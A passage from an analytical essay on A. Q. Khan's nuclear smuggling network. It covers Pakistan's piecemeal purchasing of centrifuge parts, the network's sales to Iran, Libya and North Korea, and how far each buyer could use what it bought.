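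This argument has limits, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out. The designers may have had an interest in stressing judgement and tests, because a test ban threatened their work. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own bomb material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Later programs had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. Some of the necessary skills also survive in other fields, such as nuclear power, where people handle similar materials.

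No country has tried to rebuild a bomb after a gap of two generations, so the claim that the knowledge could vanish is speculative. The narrower claim that a set of documents saves less work than one might expect has much better support.

### How the argument fits Pakistan

Pakistan is a test of this narrower claim, because it seems to have received written plans for a bomb as well as for a centrifuge. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested successfully. Pakistan still took several years to master it. MacKenzie quotes one official's remark that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis dates the gift to 1982 and thinks it did very little to speed Pakistan up. Both accounts depend on officials and news reports, so it is hard to say how complete the plans were.

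The centrifuge work fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument less neatly. They wrote about bombs, and if centrifuges depended on unwritten skill to the same extent, going from a new laboratory to first enrichment in 21 months would be remarkably fast. But besides documents, Pakistan had Khan's experience at FDO and the skill of the suppliers he knew. This is consistent with their argument, which allows that people can bring skill with them.

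Khan's team had to learn the rest by doing it, including how the cylinders behaved at speed, how to balance them and how to keep many machines running together. Khan had often visited the plant at Almelo but had not operated it. In 1987 his laboratory began publishing papers on centrifuge design calculations, including one on balancing rotors that Khan co-wrote. The papers suggest, but do not prove, that the team had struggled with problems the drawings alone could not solve.

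The long wait between 1978 and the mid-1980s may also reflect this learning. But Pakistan had to obtain or make very large numbers of parts while suppliers were coming under more pressure, so building the plant would have taken years even with perfect knowledge.

Most of the people who did the work were Pakistanis who had studied abroad. Carrigan finds this pattern in almost every successful nuclear state. Governments send some of their scientists to foreign universities and laboratories in the early years, bring them home, and almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of the program. Alam had been in London and Shah at Oxford, and neither needed to steal anything. Khan's career was an extreme version of theirs because his time abroad happened to include secret work. Carrigan complains that governments worried about weapons scientists leaving Russia after the Cold War but paid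 little attention to who was going there to train. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

### Buying the plant in pieces

No supplier would sell Pakistan a complete enrichment plant, so it bought the parts. The export rules of the time made this easier because they listed finished centrifuges but not their components. A company that would have needed a licence to sell a centrifuge could often sell valves, metal tubes or electrical equipment without one. Any single order might have had an innocent explanation, and only someone who saw many of them together would have recognised that they were for an enrichment plant.

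Front companies, which hide who is really buying, made the orders harder to connect. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) quotes a 1999 interview in which Khan told the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* that his program bought mainly through such companies, including some in Japan and Singapore. He said they added commissions of 15 to 25 percent to the original price. For a $100,000 part, Pakistan would have paid up to $25,000 extra to have another name on the order. That was a small expense for a government that wanted a bomb, though a private smuggler might have found it high.

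Pakistan has never explained its purchases in detail, but Iraq had to after its defeat in 1991, and its records give the clearest picture of what a foreign supplier can add. The leaders of Iraq's centrifuge project realised early that they could not make the components accurately enough, so they decided to order sets of parts for 50 machines from European companies while buying the equipment to make more at home. Twenty-two of their staff took a course in 1989 at Interatom, a German firm that built cascades for URENCO, without revealing why they wanted the training. Equipment suppliers often trained the buyer's staff as part of the sale.

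Small firms were especially easy to recruit with money. H&H Metalform, a German company with seven employees, had annual sales of about one million marks in 1984. Three years later Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million marks, about seven million of it profit. The firm later introduced Iraqi officials to centrifuge experts and helped them buy other machines.

Some larger firms were not much more careful. Leybold, the former employer of Khan's supplier Gotthard Lerch, offered with another German company to build Iraq a metal foundry for about $120 million. According to Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi side, the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, and even helped think of cover stories. Iraq turned the offer down. Hamza's account does not prove how the same firms dealt with Pakistan, but it is hard to believe that all of Pakistan's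 suppliers thought they were selling to a textile mill.

The best evidence that suppliers taught Pakistan skills as well as selling it parts is Frits Veerman's unconfirmed claim about training at Stork, FDO's parent company. If he was right, the firm Khan had taken secrets from later helped fill in what he had missed. Otherwise, Pakistan mostly got European skill by buying finished components through suppliers such as Henk Slebos.

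But someone who buys a part can use it without being able to make the next one, and may not know what to do when it fails. Iraq was among the most successful buyers, but it needed time to learn how to operate what it had bought, as Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article. By 1991 it had not produced enough material for a bomb. Pakistan got further, but it also had longer, since war ended Iraq's centrifuge program after less than four years.

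Pakistan kept buying abroad after it had mastered enrichment. In 1996 the Clinton administration accused China of allowing a sale of special centrifuge magnets to KRL, as Khan's laboratory was then called. That was twenty years after Khan took charge and about a decade after Kahuta had made enough material for a weapon. His preference for buying had worked, but it left Pakistan dependent on foreign suppliers for longer than PAEC's approach might have.

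### The rest of the bomb

The stolen papers were about centrifuges, and Pakistan still had to turn highly enriched uranium into a bomb. PAEC did most of the work on the country's first weapons. It had experience with uranium from the 1960s, when Munir Khan's predecessor began developing the natural uranium fuel cycle for the civil power program. PAEC kept this work after it lost control of the centrifuges, and KRL later competed with it in weapon design as well.

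China may have given Pakistan highly enriched uranium as well as a design. Dennis cites news reports that it supplied enough for two bombs, but warns that they may not be reliable. If they are right, Pakistan had bomb material before it had produced enough of its own, and the first weapon it could have built might have contained no uranium from Khan's centrifuges. Pakistan would still have needed Kahuta to build an arsenal, because it could not rely on a single gift.

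The project also needed governments that would fund it for decades. The civil service had opposed the nuclear effort in the 1960s, and the finance ministry disliked the cost. Bhutto overruled such objections. General Zia-ul-Haq kept the project going after he overthrew Bhutto in 1977, though the coup could easily have ended a secret effort so closely tied to one politician.

The two organizations kept fighting despite political support. PAEC had a contract with France for a plant at Chashma to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. From 1974 it was also building a separate plant, New Labs, outside IAEA inspection. The long negotiations with the French gave PAEC design knowledge and time to buy equipment for New Labs before American pressure on European suppliers grew. Pakistan effectively gave up on Chashma in 1980. According to Ahmed, two of Zia's advisers tried and failed to use the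 plutonium program's troubles to get rid of Munir Khan.

In 1986 PAEC began work on a reactor at Khushab to make plutonium, an idea Munir Khan had in 1972. The reactor could produce about 10 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, perhaps enough for one bomb. Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered nuclear programs, recalls being astonished to learn of a plutonium project separate from A. Q. Khan's work.

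The rivalry cost money and made enemies, but it gave Pakistan two routes to a weapon. Joshua Pollack, editor of *The Nonproliferation Review*, says in his endorsement of Ahmed's book that the program succeeded despite the infighting. He is probably right about the daily work, where PAEC and KRL could have shared staff and suppliers, but this is less obvious for the program as a whole. PAEC had a strong motive to finish its reactor once Khan was claiming credit for the bomb, and competition may have kept both sides working harder than a single agency would have.

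The timing of the plutonium work is also the best argument that Khan's part mattered. The Khushab reactor was ready only by 1998, so for more than a decade Kahuta was Pakistan's main domestic source of bomb material. The weapons Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, after India's tests earlier that month, probably depended mostly on uranium from centrifuges based on Khan's stolen drawings. PAEC might have built a centrifuge plant without the drawings, but it had not done so when he arrived, and how much time he saved is a separate question.

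Khan promoted a simpler story, in which he rescued a failing project and became the father of the bomb. Ahmed argues that Khan made up the rescue and could spread the story because Bhutto listened to him. Ahmed's argument is mostly convincing, though it risks making PAEC look more capable than it was. Nuclear Engineering International is more balanced, writing that Pakistan relied "partly" on stolen URENCO technology.

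"One man's theft" fairly describes where the first centrifuge designs and much of the first shopping list came from. It leaves out the decision to build a bomb, the scientists who corrected the drawings, the foreign firms that made the parts and the people who designed the weapon. So premise (B) holds for Pakistan, but Pakistan already had an atomic energy agency with foreign-trained scientists and a government prepared to pay almost any price. A recipient with less would have needed much more from Khan. The phrase also omits most of what Khan himself did. He spent a few years near Dutch secrets, then a quarter of a century running a laboratory and buying for it. Without that later work, PAEC might never have used his drawings.

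## How a purchasing operation became a sales network

Premise (C) is that an insider's knowledge can spread to other countries able to use it. Passing it on took fewer new people than one might expect, because many of those who sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya had spent years buying it for Pakistan, and they kept using the same brokers and front companies. Khan's own position had changed much more, since he had relied on lenient bosses to get near the secrets in the Netherlands but was in charge in Pakistan.

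### Spare machines and unchecked orders

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving from the P-1 to the P-2, which spins faster and enriches more, and this left him with P-1 machines and parts that Pakistan no longer needed. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of the dossier *Nuclear black markets* (2007) from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, treats this surplus as the start of the export business. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) points to another asset, the work Khan had already done to collect centrifuge parts. Exporting countries had deliberately made the parts hard to collect, and Khan had spent a lot of time and money doing it, so other governments would pay to avoid doing the same.

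Surplus can't be the whole explanation, because Khan was also ordering more than Pakistan needed. By the time Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 machines, around 2000, the network was arranging for factories outside Pakistan to make new parts.

Khan's suppliers had their own reasons to continue. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) lists profit and extra work for his foreign partners as business motives for the exports. According to the IISS dossier, the Europeans could earn much more from exports than Pakistan had paid them for the same skills in manufacturing, logistics and finance. Pakistan went on importing for its own program, largely separately, so the network added a sales business while keeping its purchasing business.

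It is unclear whether Iran or Khan approached the other first. In the mid-1980s Iran asked Pakistan's government for nuclear technology. General Zia, according to his aides, told his officials to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything substantial. Iranian agents then seem to have looked for another source, and the first confirmed contacts with Khan's people date from 1987. His laboratory published its first papers on centrifuges that year, and these may have served as advertising. At a meeting in Dubai the network gave the Iranians a one-page handwritten list of items for sale, with prices reportedly ranging from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. The Iranians bought about $3 million worth.

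Hardly anyone in Pakistan was in a position to notice. Only the president had the authority to question what Khan imported or exported, and Zia left him alone as long as he produced results. Khan's foreign travel was a state secret. The guards at KRL reported to him and were there to protect the laboratory from foreign spies. Many were army officers close to retirement who, as Clary points out, were already thinking about their next income and had reason to stay on good terms with him. Four agencies screened ordinary staff, but top officials were screened only by their own organizations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself.

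These arrangements made some sense when the aim was to get parts into Pakistan without foreign governments finding out. During the 1980s, weapons for the war in Afghanistan also passed secretly through the country, and customs officers had learned not to ask about unusual cargo. But the same exemptions let Khan ship goods out of the country. An auditor could have spotted the excess orders only by comparing them with the number of machines at Kahuta, which was presumably one of the program's best-kept secrets.

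### Who did what

The IISS dossier counts at least 30 companies and middlemen that sold nuclear goods through the network, and estimates that about 50 people may have been actively involved. The network had no fixed hierarchy, and parts of it sometimes operated without Khan.

Khan supplied the drawings, sample machines and the laboratory's old stock. He also had a reputation no other dealer could offer, because buyers knew that Pakistan had already enriched uranium with these machines.

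Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled shipping and money. He ran a family computer company, SMB Group, and met Khan in the 1980s through a contract to sell air conditioners to KRL. Much of what outsiders know about him comes from his own statements in the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). He said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to an apartment Khan used in Dubai. Tahir said his involvement began with this deal, but the IISS dossier reports that he was already at the Dubai meetings of 1987. He had good reason to give the police the later date.

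Most of the engineering came from Europeans who had worked for Pakistan. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss mechanical engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. He prepared safety valves and other parts himself and arranged for several European companies to make more. His son Urs ran production at a factory in Malaysia, and another son, Marco, owned a firm that supplied machines for it. Gotthard Lerch, the former Leybold employee, may have helped arrange the first contact with Iran, in Switzerland. According to Tahir, Lerch later tried and failed to get pipes from South Africa for a workshop in Libya, although the Libyans had already paid for them.

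Peter Griffin, a British businessman, had a trading firm in Dubai called Gulf Technical Industries. Tahir told the police that Griffin drew up the plan for the Libyan workshop, supplied a lathe and a furnace for it, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to run the lathe. If that is true, Griffin was selling some of the practised skill that drawings leave out. He denies any wrongdoing.

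The South African part of the network began in Dubai in 1999, when Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser a commission to have "certain pipe-work systems" manufactured. Wisser, a German living in South Africa, had sold vacuum pumps to Pakistan in the 1980s. He brought in Johan Meyer, whose engineering firm was called Tradefin. Both men had worked for South Africa's own nuclear weapons program before the country gave it up. Together with Daniel Geiges, a Swiss colleague, they built the steel system that feeds gas into a cascade and draws it off. It filled 11 large shipping containers and was worth an estimated $33 million. South African police found containers of centrifuge-plant equipment, and IAEA inspectors sealed them.

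The network also asked Tradefin to make rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside the P-2. Tradefin gave up, either because the two sides could not agree on a price or because Tradefin could not get the right steel. The network considered making rotors in Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia, but eventually decided that the Libyans should make them at home. This seriously limits premise (C), because although the network could divide a centrifuge into a hundred orders and find workshops for most of them, it apparently could not find anyone outside Pakistan to make the most difficult part.

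Few members of the network spent long in prison. Albright and Hinderstein reported that Meyer admitted to prosecutors he had known the equipment was for a uranium enrichment plant. Prosecutors withdrew the charges against him, and the police then arrested Wisser and Geiges, according to *Dawn*. The two men and Wisser's company made a plea and sentence agreement in September 2007, which is listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010). A Swiss court sentenced the three Tinners in 2012. Urs received 50 months, Marco 41 months and their father a suspended term, but the sons had already spent enough time in custody to go free. Lerch went on trial in Mannheim in 2006. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial and released him in 2008. Selim Alguadis, whose Turkish company assembled electrical parts, said he did not know the parts were going to Libya.

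Pakistan detained many people but prosecuted none of them. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to the US Congress on the dossier he had edited, Fitzpatrick (2007) said that only a handful of about 40 publicly identified associates were in prison. He gave several reasons, including that secret intelligence was difficult to use as evidence in court. The network had broken no law in some of the countries involved.

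### One order from Malaysia to Dubai

An order for aluminium parts shows how little most participants needed to know. In 2001 Tahir was planning to make centrifuge components in Turkey but chose Malaysia instead, where he had family connections through his wife. Malaysia also had weak export controls and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate limits on nuclear exports.

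He approached Scomi, an oil and gas company, with what looked like a plan to make parts for that industry. The work went to a small engineering firm that became a Scomi subsidiary on 4 December 2001 under the name Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE. Its factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. Malaysian Police put the value of the order at about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. The IISS dossier describes a similar amount, a two-year contract for $3.5 million.

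The contract was in the name of Griffin's firm, Gulf Technical Industries. Griffin said that Tahir had forged the documents. But the Malaysian police found a brief note dated 10 March 2001, allegedly signed by Griffin, that recommended machinery for the factory. Urs Tinner later installed one of the recommended machines. Tahir said he had considered Griffin to run production but found him unsuitable. If Griffin really signed the note, it would suggest that he gave early advice, but it doesn't show that he signed the contract or knew what the parts were for.

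The Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal, supplied the raw material, 300 tonnes of aluminium in bars and tubes. No export rule covered the metal, and many industries use it, so the supplier may have seen only a large order from an engineering firm.

Urs Tinner joined SCOPE as a full-time consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation. He imported and set up the machines, several of them bought through his father, and showed the staff how to make the parts. When a component was finished, he took back the drawing, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and he erased the drawings on the factory's computer. The staff thought he was careful and suspected nothing. They saw 14 types of part, out of about 100 in a complete centrifuge, and none of the rotating parts.

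SCOPE sent the goods to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all addressed to Aryash Trading Company. The police also found an August 2002 delivery note for a consignment to Gulf Technical Industries, which Tinner had redirected to another Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. SCOPE's paperwork showed no destination beyond Dubai. According to the police, only Tahir and Tinner knew about any arrangements for sending the parts on to Libya. Tahir later put some of them on the BBC China, which Western governments diverted to Italy in October 2003. The boxes from SCOPE held about 25,000 parts of nine types.

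Tinner left the factory that month, taking his personnel file and the hard disk from his computer. He later said that he had helped end Libya's program, so he may have had more than one reason for secrecy.

Scomi's spokesperson told Energy News Bulletin that SCOPE had made the parts in good faith for what it thought was the oil and gas industry. The police reached the same conclusion, which deserves some caution because the prime minister, whose son controlled Scomi, had ordered the investigation. The United States also imposed sanctions on Scomi's chief executive in 2009, though it lifted them in 2011.

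Even so, the company's story is believable, at least for the people in the factory. SCOPE packed the parts in boxes with its own logo on them, which a knowing smuggler would probably have avoided. Tinner would also have had less need to remove the drawings if everyone around him had known what the parts were for. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The experts may have wanted to protect a Malaysian company, but centrifuge casings do look much like other metal casings.

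Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE, the best-known factory in the network, was responsible for only 15 percent of the components meant for Libya. Tahir needed roughly half a dozen such workshops.

### Why Khan sold

Money was clearly one of Khan's motives. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq enrichment technology and a bomb design on his behalf, for $5 million in advance and a 10 percent commission on everything Iraq bought through him. Iraqi intelligence officers wrote that they thought the motive was money. Laufer treated the memo recording the offer as unproven, but the IISS dossier reports that IAEA officials were fully convinced the offer was genuine.

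If they were right, the offer to Iraq also counts against the idea that Khan was following a political plan. He had recently sold centrifuge technology to Iran, which had just fought an eight-year war against Iraq. It is hard to think of a political cause that would have led someone to arm both countries.

Khan said he was helping the Muslim cause, and Albright and Hinderstein accept pan-Islamism as one of his motives. But religion cannot explain his sales to North Korea. He also reportedly told his interrogators that more nuclear states would take Western attention off Pakistan, an explanation the dossier finds convincing. It fits his resentment of Western governments, which had put him on trial while Western companies were competing for his business.

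Pride and rivalry probably mattered as well. The missiles that Pakistan bought from North Korea let KRL test one of its own in 1998, a year before PAEC could test a competing design. When the government removed Khan from KRL in March 2001, he may have wanted to prove that he could build an enrichment plant anywhere. He could have had all of these motives at once, and he probably would have ranked them differently in 1987 than in 2001.

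### What the state ordered, allowed or missed

People usually explain the sales in one of three ways: Khan acted alone for money, the army directed him, or the state gave him freedom and did not monitor him. Khan's own statements don't settle the question, because his televised confession supports the first explanation and his letter of December 2003 supports the second. In the letter, he claimed that the government had sanctioned and encouraged his help to Iran and North Korea, according to *Libya Nuclear Chronology*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of press reports. He also mentioned Libya, but the summary does not specify the context.

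The main evidence against the government is how long the trade lasted and how large it was. Clary lists critics' questions, such as how Khan could use military cargo planes without the army's knowledge, and why nobody wondered about his wealth when he bought a hotel in West Africa and named it after his wife. KRL also offered its goods openly. At a trade fair in Karachi in 2000, its staff told a visitor that everything in a glossy brochure was for sale, including all the components of an enrichment plant.

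Pakistani officials reply that Western governments complained about Khan but never gave them information they could act on. Those governments had always tried to obstruct Pakistan's program, so a request to remove its most successful manager looked like another attempt to do so. Clary finds that the dates don't all fit either explanation, that Khan acted on his own or that the state was responsible. Responsibility may differ from customer to customer.

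The strongest evidence of army involvement in the dealings with Iran concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991. He wanted Pakistan to join Iran in "strategic defiance" of the United States. According to the US ambassador, Robert Oakley, and a senior Pentagon official, Beg threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington stopped selling Pakistan arms. Two unnamed former Pakistani officials said that in 1989 Iran's president asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's daughter, to approve a nuclear deal that Beg had started, and that she refused. Beg denies authorising any transfer. He says that, by Bhutto's own account, the Iranians had approached her.

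The dates of the sales to Iran do not fit the view that Beg was the main culprit. The 1987 sale took place while Zia was still in charge, and Zia had refused to share sensitive technology. The next sale came in 1993 and 1994, after Beg had retired. Iran says it had no contact with the network between these deals, which would mean that Khan sold it nothing while Beg was army chief. Iran's account is weak evidence, since it hid many other things from inspectors, but nobody has produced evidence of a sale from those years.

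The cash in the briefcases and the use of foreign businessmen look more like private dealing than state policy. But several of Benazir Bhutto's advisers reportedly encouraged Khan's meetings with the Iranians, so he may well have believed he had support. Press Trust of India's *A Q Khan's nuke technology helps Iran* (2007) reported that IISS, when it released its dossier, said Khan "probably had some signal, if not explicit permission, from his superiors". IISS found no evidence of a clear order. The Iranian case therefore fits the third account best, with the addition that some powerful people probably approved.

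The case against the army is much stronger for the transfers to North Korea. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles through a secret government deal, and some of the centrifuges probably travelled on Pakistani air force planes or on aircraft chartered from firms with air force connections. Khan's foreign partners are not known to have taken part. In 1996 Pakistan had only enough foreign currency for about three weeks of imports, so paying partly in centrifuges would have been tempting. Khan reportedly claimed that three successive army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew about his nuclear dealings with North Korea, which military officers strongly deny. No public evidence shows that the North Koreans paid Khan for the centrifuges, although Pakistan's government would have had a strong reason to publish such evidence because it would have supported the story that he acted for himself.

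Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash for the missiles. This is quite plausible, since the price is in line with estimates for similar missiles and the country's defence budget was around $3 billion a year. Clary adds that Pakistan already had better Chinese missiles by 1997, when the exchange supposedly happened. So Pakistan could have managed without a barter, although that doesn't prove there wasn't one.

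Musharraf's 2006 memoir, quoted in the IISS dossier, was meant to put the blame on Khan. In it he wrote that in early 1999, when he was army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He summoned Khan, who denied it. Even by this account, the army had a specific warning and left Khan in charge of the laboratory for another two years.

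In 2000, acting on a foreign tip, Pakistani intelligence officers searched a chartered plane that was about to leave for North Korea. They found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. If the army had been running the centrifuge trade, it would have had little reason to search the plane, unless the searchers had not been told about the trade. Most likely, some senior officers knew about the transfers and accepted them as part of a useful relationship. It is unclear whether anyone ordered them. Albright and Hinderstein also consider North Korea the customer that the government most likely knew about or approved.

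The Libya deal is the best evidence that Khan acted on his own. Pakistan had no military or ideological ties with Libya when the deal began in 1997, and relations had been poor since Zia hanged Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a friend of the Libyan leader, in 1979. According to the United States, Libya paid the network at least $100 million. That was a fortune for Khan and his partners, but very little for a state risking its alliance with Washington, especially after September 2001. The network also included a bomb design as a kind of bonus, whereas a government would probably have been more careful with one of its most valuable secrets.

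Some of the goods sold to Libya did come from Pakistan. Tahir told the Malaysian police that planes carried uranium gas and complete centrifuges from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 or 2002. If his vague dates are right, some flights may have left after Khan lost his post, in which case someone still working at the laboratory must have helped him. That would point to poor control over the laboratory's stock, and perhaps loyal former subordinates, more than an order from the army.

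Most deliveries to Libya came after Pakistan's government removed Khan from KRL for resisting its attempts to control his foreign dealings. By then the centrifuge drawings were on compact discs and factories in several countries were making the parts. Removing him came too late to stop him, much as moving him away from enrichment work had in the Netherlands in 1975.

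## What Libya, Iran and North Korea did with the same designs

Libya bought more from Khan's network than Iran did, and probably more than North Korea, but it was the only one of the three that never enriched uranium. All three worked from Pakistan's P-1 and P-2 centrifuge designs. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure* reported the IAEA's first public confirmation that a single black-market network had supplied both Iran and Libya. Premise (C) requires buyers who can use what they are sold, and these three differed greatly in their ability to do so.

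### Absorption capacity

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery describes absorption capacity, a recipient's ability to use what it acquires, as including money, a mature organization and the freedom to concentrate on a problem and experiment. A country also needs engineers, materials and supporting industries that suit the technology. Designers take some of these for granted, such as a nearby precision engineering firm. In a country without them, the same design may help very little, and it can even set a program back by committing it to a machine it can't make.

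Montgomery adds that the states seeking help are often the ones least able to use it. If he is right, comparing Khan's customers probably understates how much the designs could have helped a more industrial country, although such a country would have needed them less.

What each state could do before Khan's deliveries, or in other fields, is better evidence of its capacity than whether its program failed. Inferring low capacity from the failure and then using it to explain the failure is circular. Buying abroad is not in itself a sign of weakness. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) counts roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years, and almost all of them relied on foreign supplies for something important.

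Khan said, in a remark quoted by Montgomery, that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". The claim suited Khan because it made his sales look harmless. It was true of Libya, but Iran eventually proved him wrong.

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with Khan | Declined an offer in 1984; deals in 1991, 1997 and 2000 | Deals in 1987 and 1993–94 | Late 1990s onward; exact dates uncertain |
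| Known deliveries | 20 assembled P-1s, most parts for 200 more, two P-2s, some of the parts for 10,000 P-2s, just under 2 tonnes of uranium gas, weapon drawings | Parts of one or two P-1s with drawings; later, parts for 500 P-1s and drawings of the P-2 | About 12 to 24 centrifuges, drawings, coaching |
| Price | At least $100 million | $3 million, possibly paid twice; total unknown | Unknown; possibly part of a trade for missiles |
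| Abilities of its own | A research reactor, but almost no relevant industry | Engineers and workshops that learned to copy most parts | Its own plutonium and missile programs |
| Working by 2003 | Single machines; no complete cascade | Test machines, with a pilot plant under construction | Unknown, but buying for thousands of machines |
| Working by 2010 | Nothing | Thousands of machines, enriching to as much as 20 percent | A hall of about 2,000 machines, according to its builders |

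### Libya

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had money and had long wanted nuclear weapons. In the 1970s he tried to buy them ready-made from China, France, India and the Soviet Union, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter in the IISS dossier. He also reportedly gave Zulfikar Ali Bhutto between $100 million and $500 million, but got little in return beyond an offer to train Libyan staff.

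The dossier also says that Libya passed Pakistan 450 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's final overview of the program, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008). Libya told inspectors that it had imported 2,263 tonnes between 1978 and 1981, and they found a matching quantity in storage. Libya could have given away 450 tonnes only if it had bought more than it declared.

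Khan's earliest known offer to a foreign government was to Libya, in January 1984. He told a senior official how a country could obtain material for a bomb and what it would need, then offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya lacked the people and industry for it, and Libya declined. Pakistan had few spare P-1 centrifuges until the mid-1980s, so Khan seems to have been willing to sell the technology before he had surplus machines to get rid of.

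Libya left this meeting out of the history it gave inspectors in 2003. The IAEA learned of the early contacts only in 2007, from members of the network, so older accounts date the start of the Libyan deal to 1997.

The official's judgement in 1984 looks sound. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians with centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, but Libya said they had not made one that worked by the time he left. The IISS dossier, however, says Libya had run a single machine from Germany. The IAEA had better access, including to people who took part, but it called Libya's account only "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses that phrase when it has found nothing to contradict a statement but lacks the information to confirm it.

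Libya came back to Khan in 1989. By January 1991 it had a deal and had received some P-1 drawings and components, but its officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid. They set up a scientific committee to study the drawings. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo in 1992, and the rest of the equipment sat in a warehouse in Dubai, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Iranian scientists told the IAEA they had seen the stored equipment and received some of it. Iran may therefore have received centrifuge parts the network had meant for Libya.

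In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its program, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. According to the IISS dossier, the components did not include rotors or magnets, so Libya could not have completed the 200 without further supplies. Libya had trouble even with the assembled machines. It completed its first successful test of a single one by October 2000, about three years after the delivery. Khan's own laboratory, by contrast, had begun enriching uranium less than two years after it was founded.

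Libya then began to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002 it took them down to move them to another site for security reasons. The IISS dossier reports that the smallest was finished and under vacuum by then, while the IAEA's later overview says none was complete. Libya said it had never put uranium gas into any of the machines, and the IAEA found nothing to suggest otherwise.

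By that time Libya had ordered a far bigger plant. It received two sample P-2s in September 2000, one of which was not suitable for use with uranium gas, according to Albright and Hinderstein. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the number to 10,000. The network had promised a turnkey plant, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, with training and technical help afterwards. This was different from what Khan had described in 1984, and it makes the order look less reckless for a country that had just got its first P-1 to work. Khan's people even suggested that the Libyans disguise the centrifuge sheds as goat or camel farms.

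Libya lacked the capacity to absorb the technology and was, in effect, trying to buy that capacity from the network. Countries without much industry buy power stations in the same way. But the buyer then depends on the seller for everything, including long-term advice, and the IISS dossier suggests that the network preferred this arrangement.

The network could not deliver everything either. P-2 centrifuge parts began to arrive in Libya in quantity in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. Libya, the least experienced customer, was left to make the rotors, which are the hardest component.

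Libya would also have had trouble getting uranium gas for the centrifuges. The network had agreed to supply 20 tonnes, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) records that Libya received only three cylinders, which held just under 2 tonnes, roughly what a small pilot plant would need. Libya had plenty of uranium concentrate but no means of turning it into gas. In 1986 it had bought a small conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the plant was not designed for the last step of that process, and Libya never finished assembling it.

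When American and British officials arrived in Libya around the end of 2003, they found many of the centrifuge parts still in unopened boxes. Some of what Libya had ordered never arrived. A US State Department official suggested that the suppliers may have cheated the Libyans, that someone may have sent the goods back, or that a third party may have them, according to the Arms Control Association.

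Libya did no better with the weapon drawings it received in late 2001 or early 2002. The set was about 95 percent complete and more detailed than anything in public sources. Libya described it as a bonus, although the IISS dossier gives a price of $20 million to $50 million. Libya said it had never acted on the documents. The IAEA was sceptical at first, but after visiting military institutes, workshops and universities it concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon. According to the IISS dossier, Iran, Iraq or North Korea could probably have filled in the missing drawings.

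Libya had earlier bought other designs it couldn't use. In the 1980s another middleman supplied two boxes of microfiches with plans for four nuclear facilities, including a plant to extract plutonium. The engineers who drew the plans knew only that the work was secret and that the client's country was hot and dry. The plans left out some of the most sensitive parts, and Libya never chose a site.

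A shortage of engineers is only part of the explanation. *Unclear Physics* (2016), a comparison of the Iraqi and Libyan programs by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that Gaddafi had weakened the Libyan state so much that it could not plan or supervise such a project. The IAEA's account fits her argument. Libya changed the bodies in charge of the program several times between 1986 and 2003, and told inspectors that it had lost records in the reorganizations. This may have been an excuse for missing papers, but Libya cooperated well with inspectors in other respects.

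Montgomery also raises the possibility that Gaddafi never wanted a bomb very much and kept the program partly to bargain with. The size of the P-2 order counts somewhat against this, because a much cheaper program would have given him something to trade.

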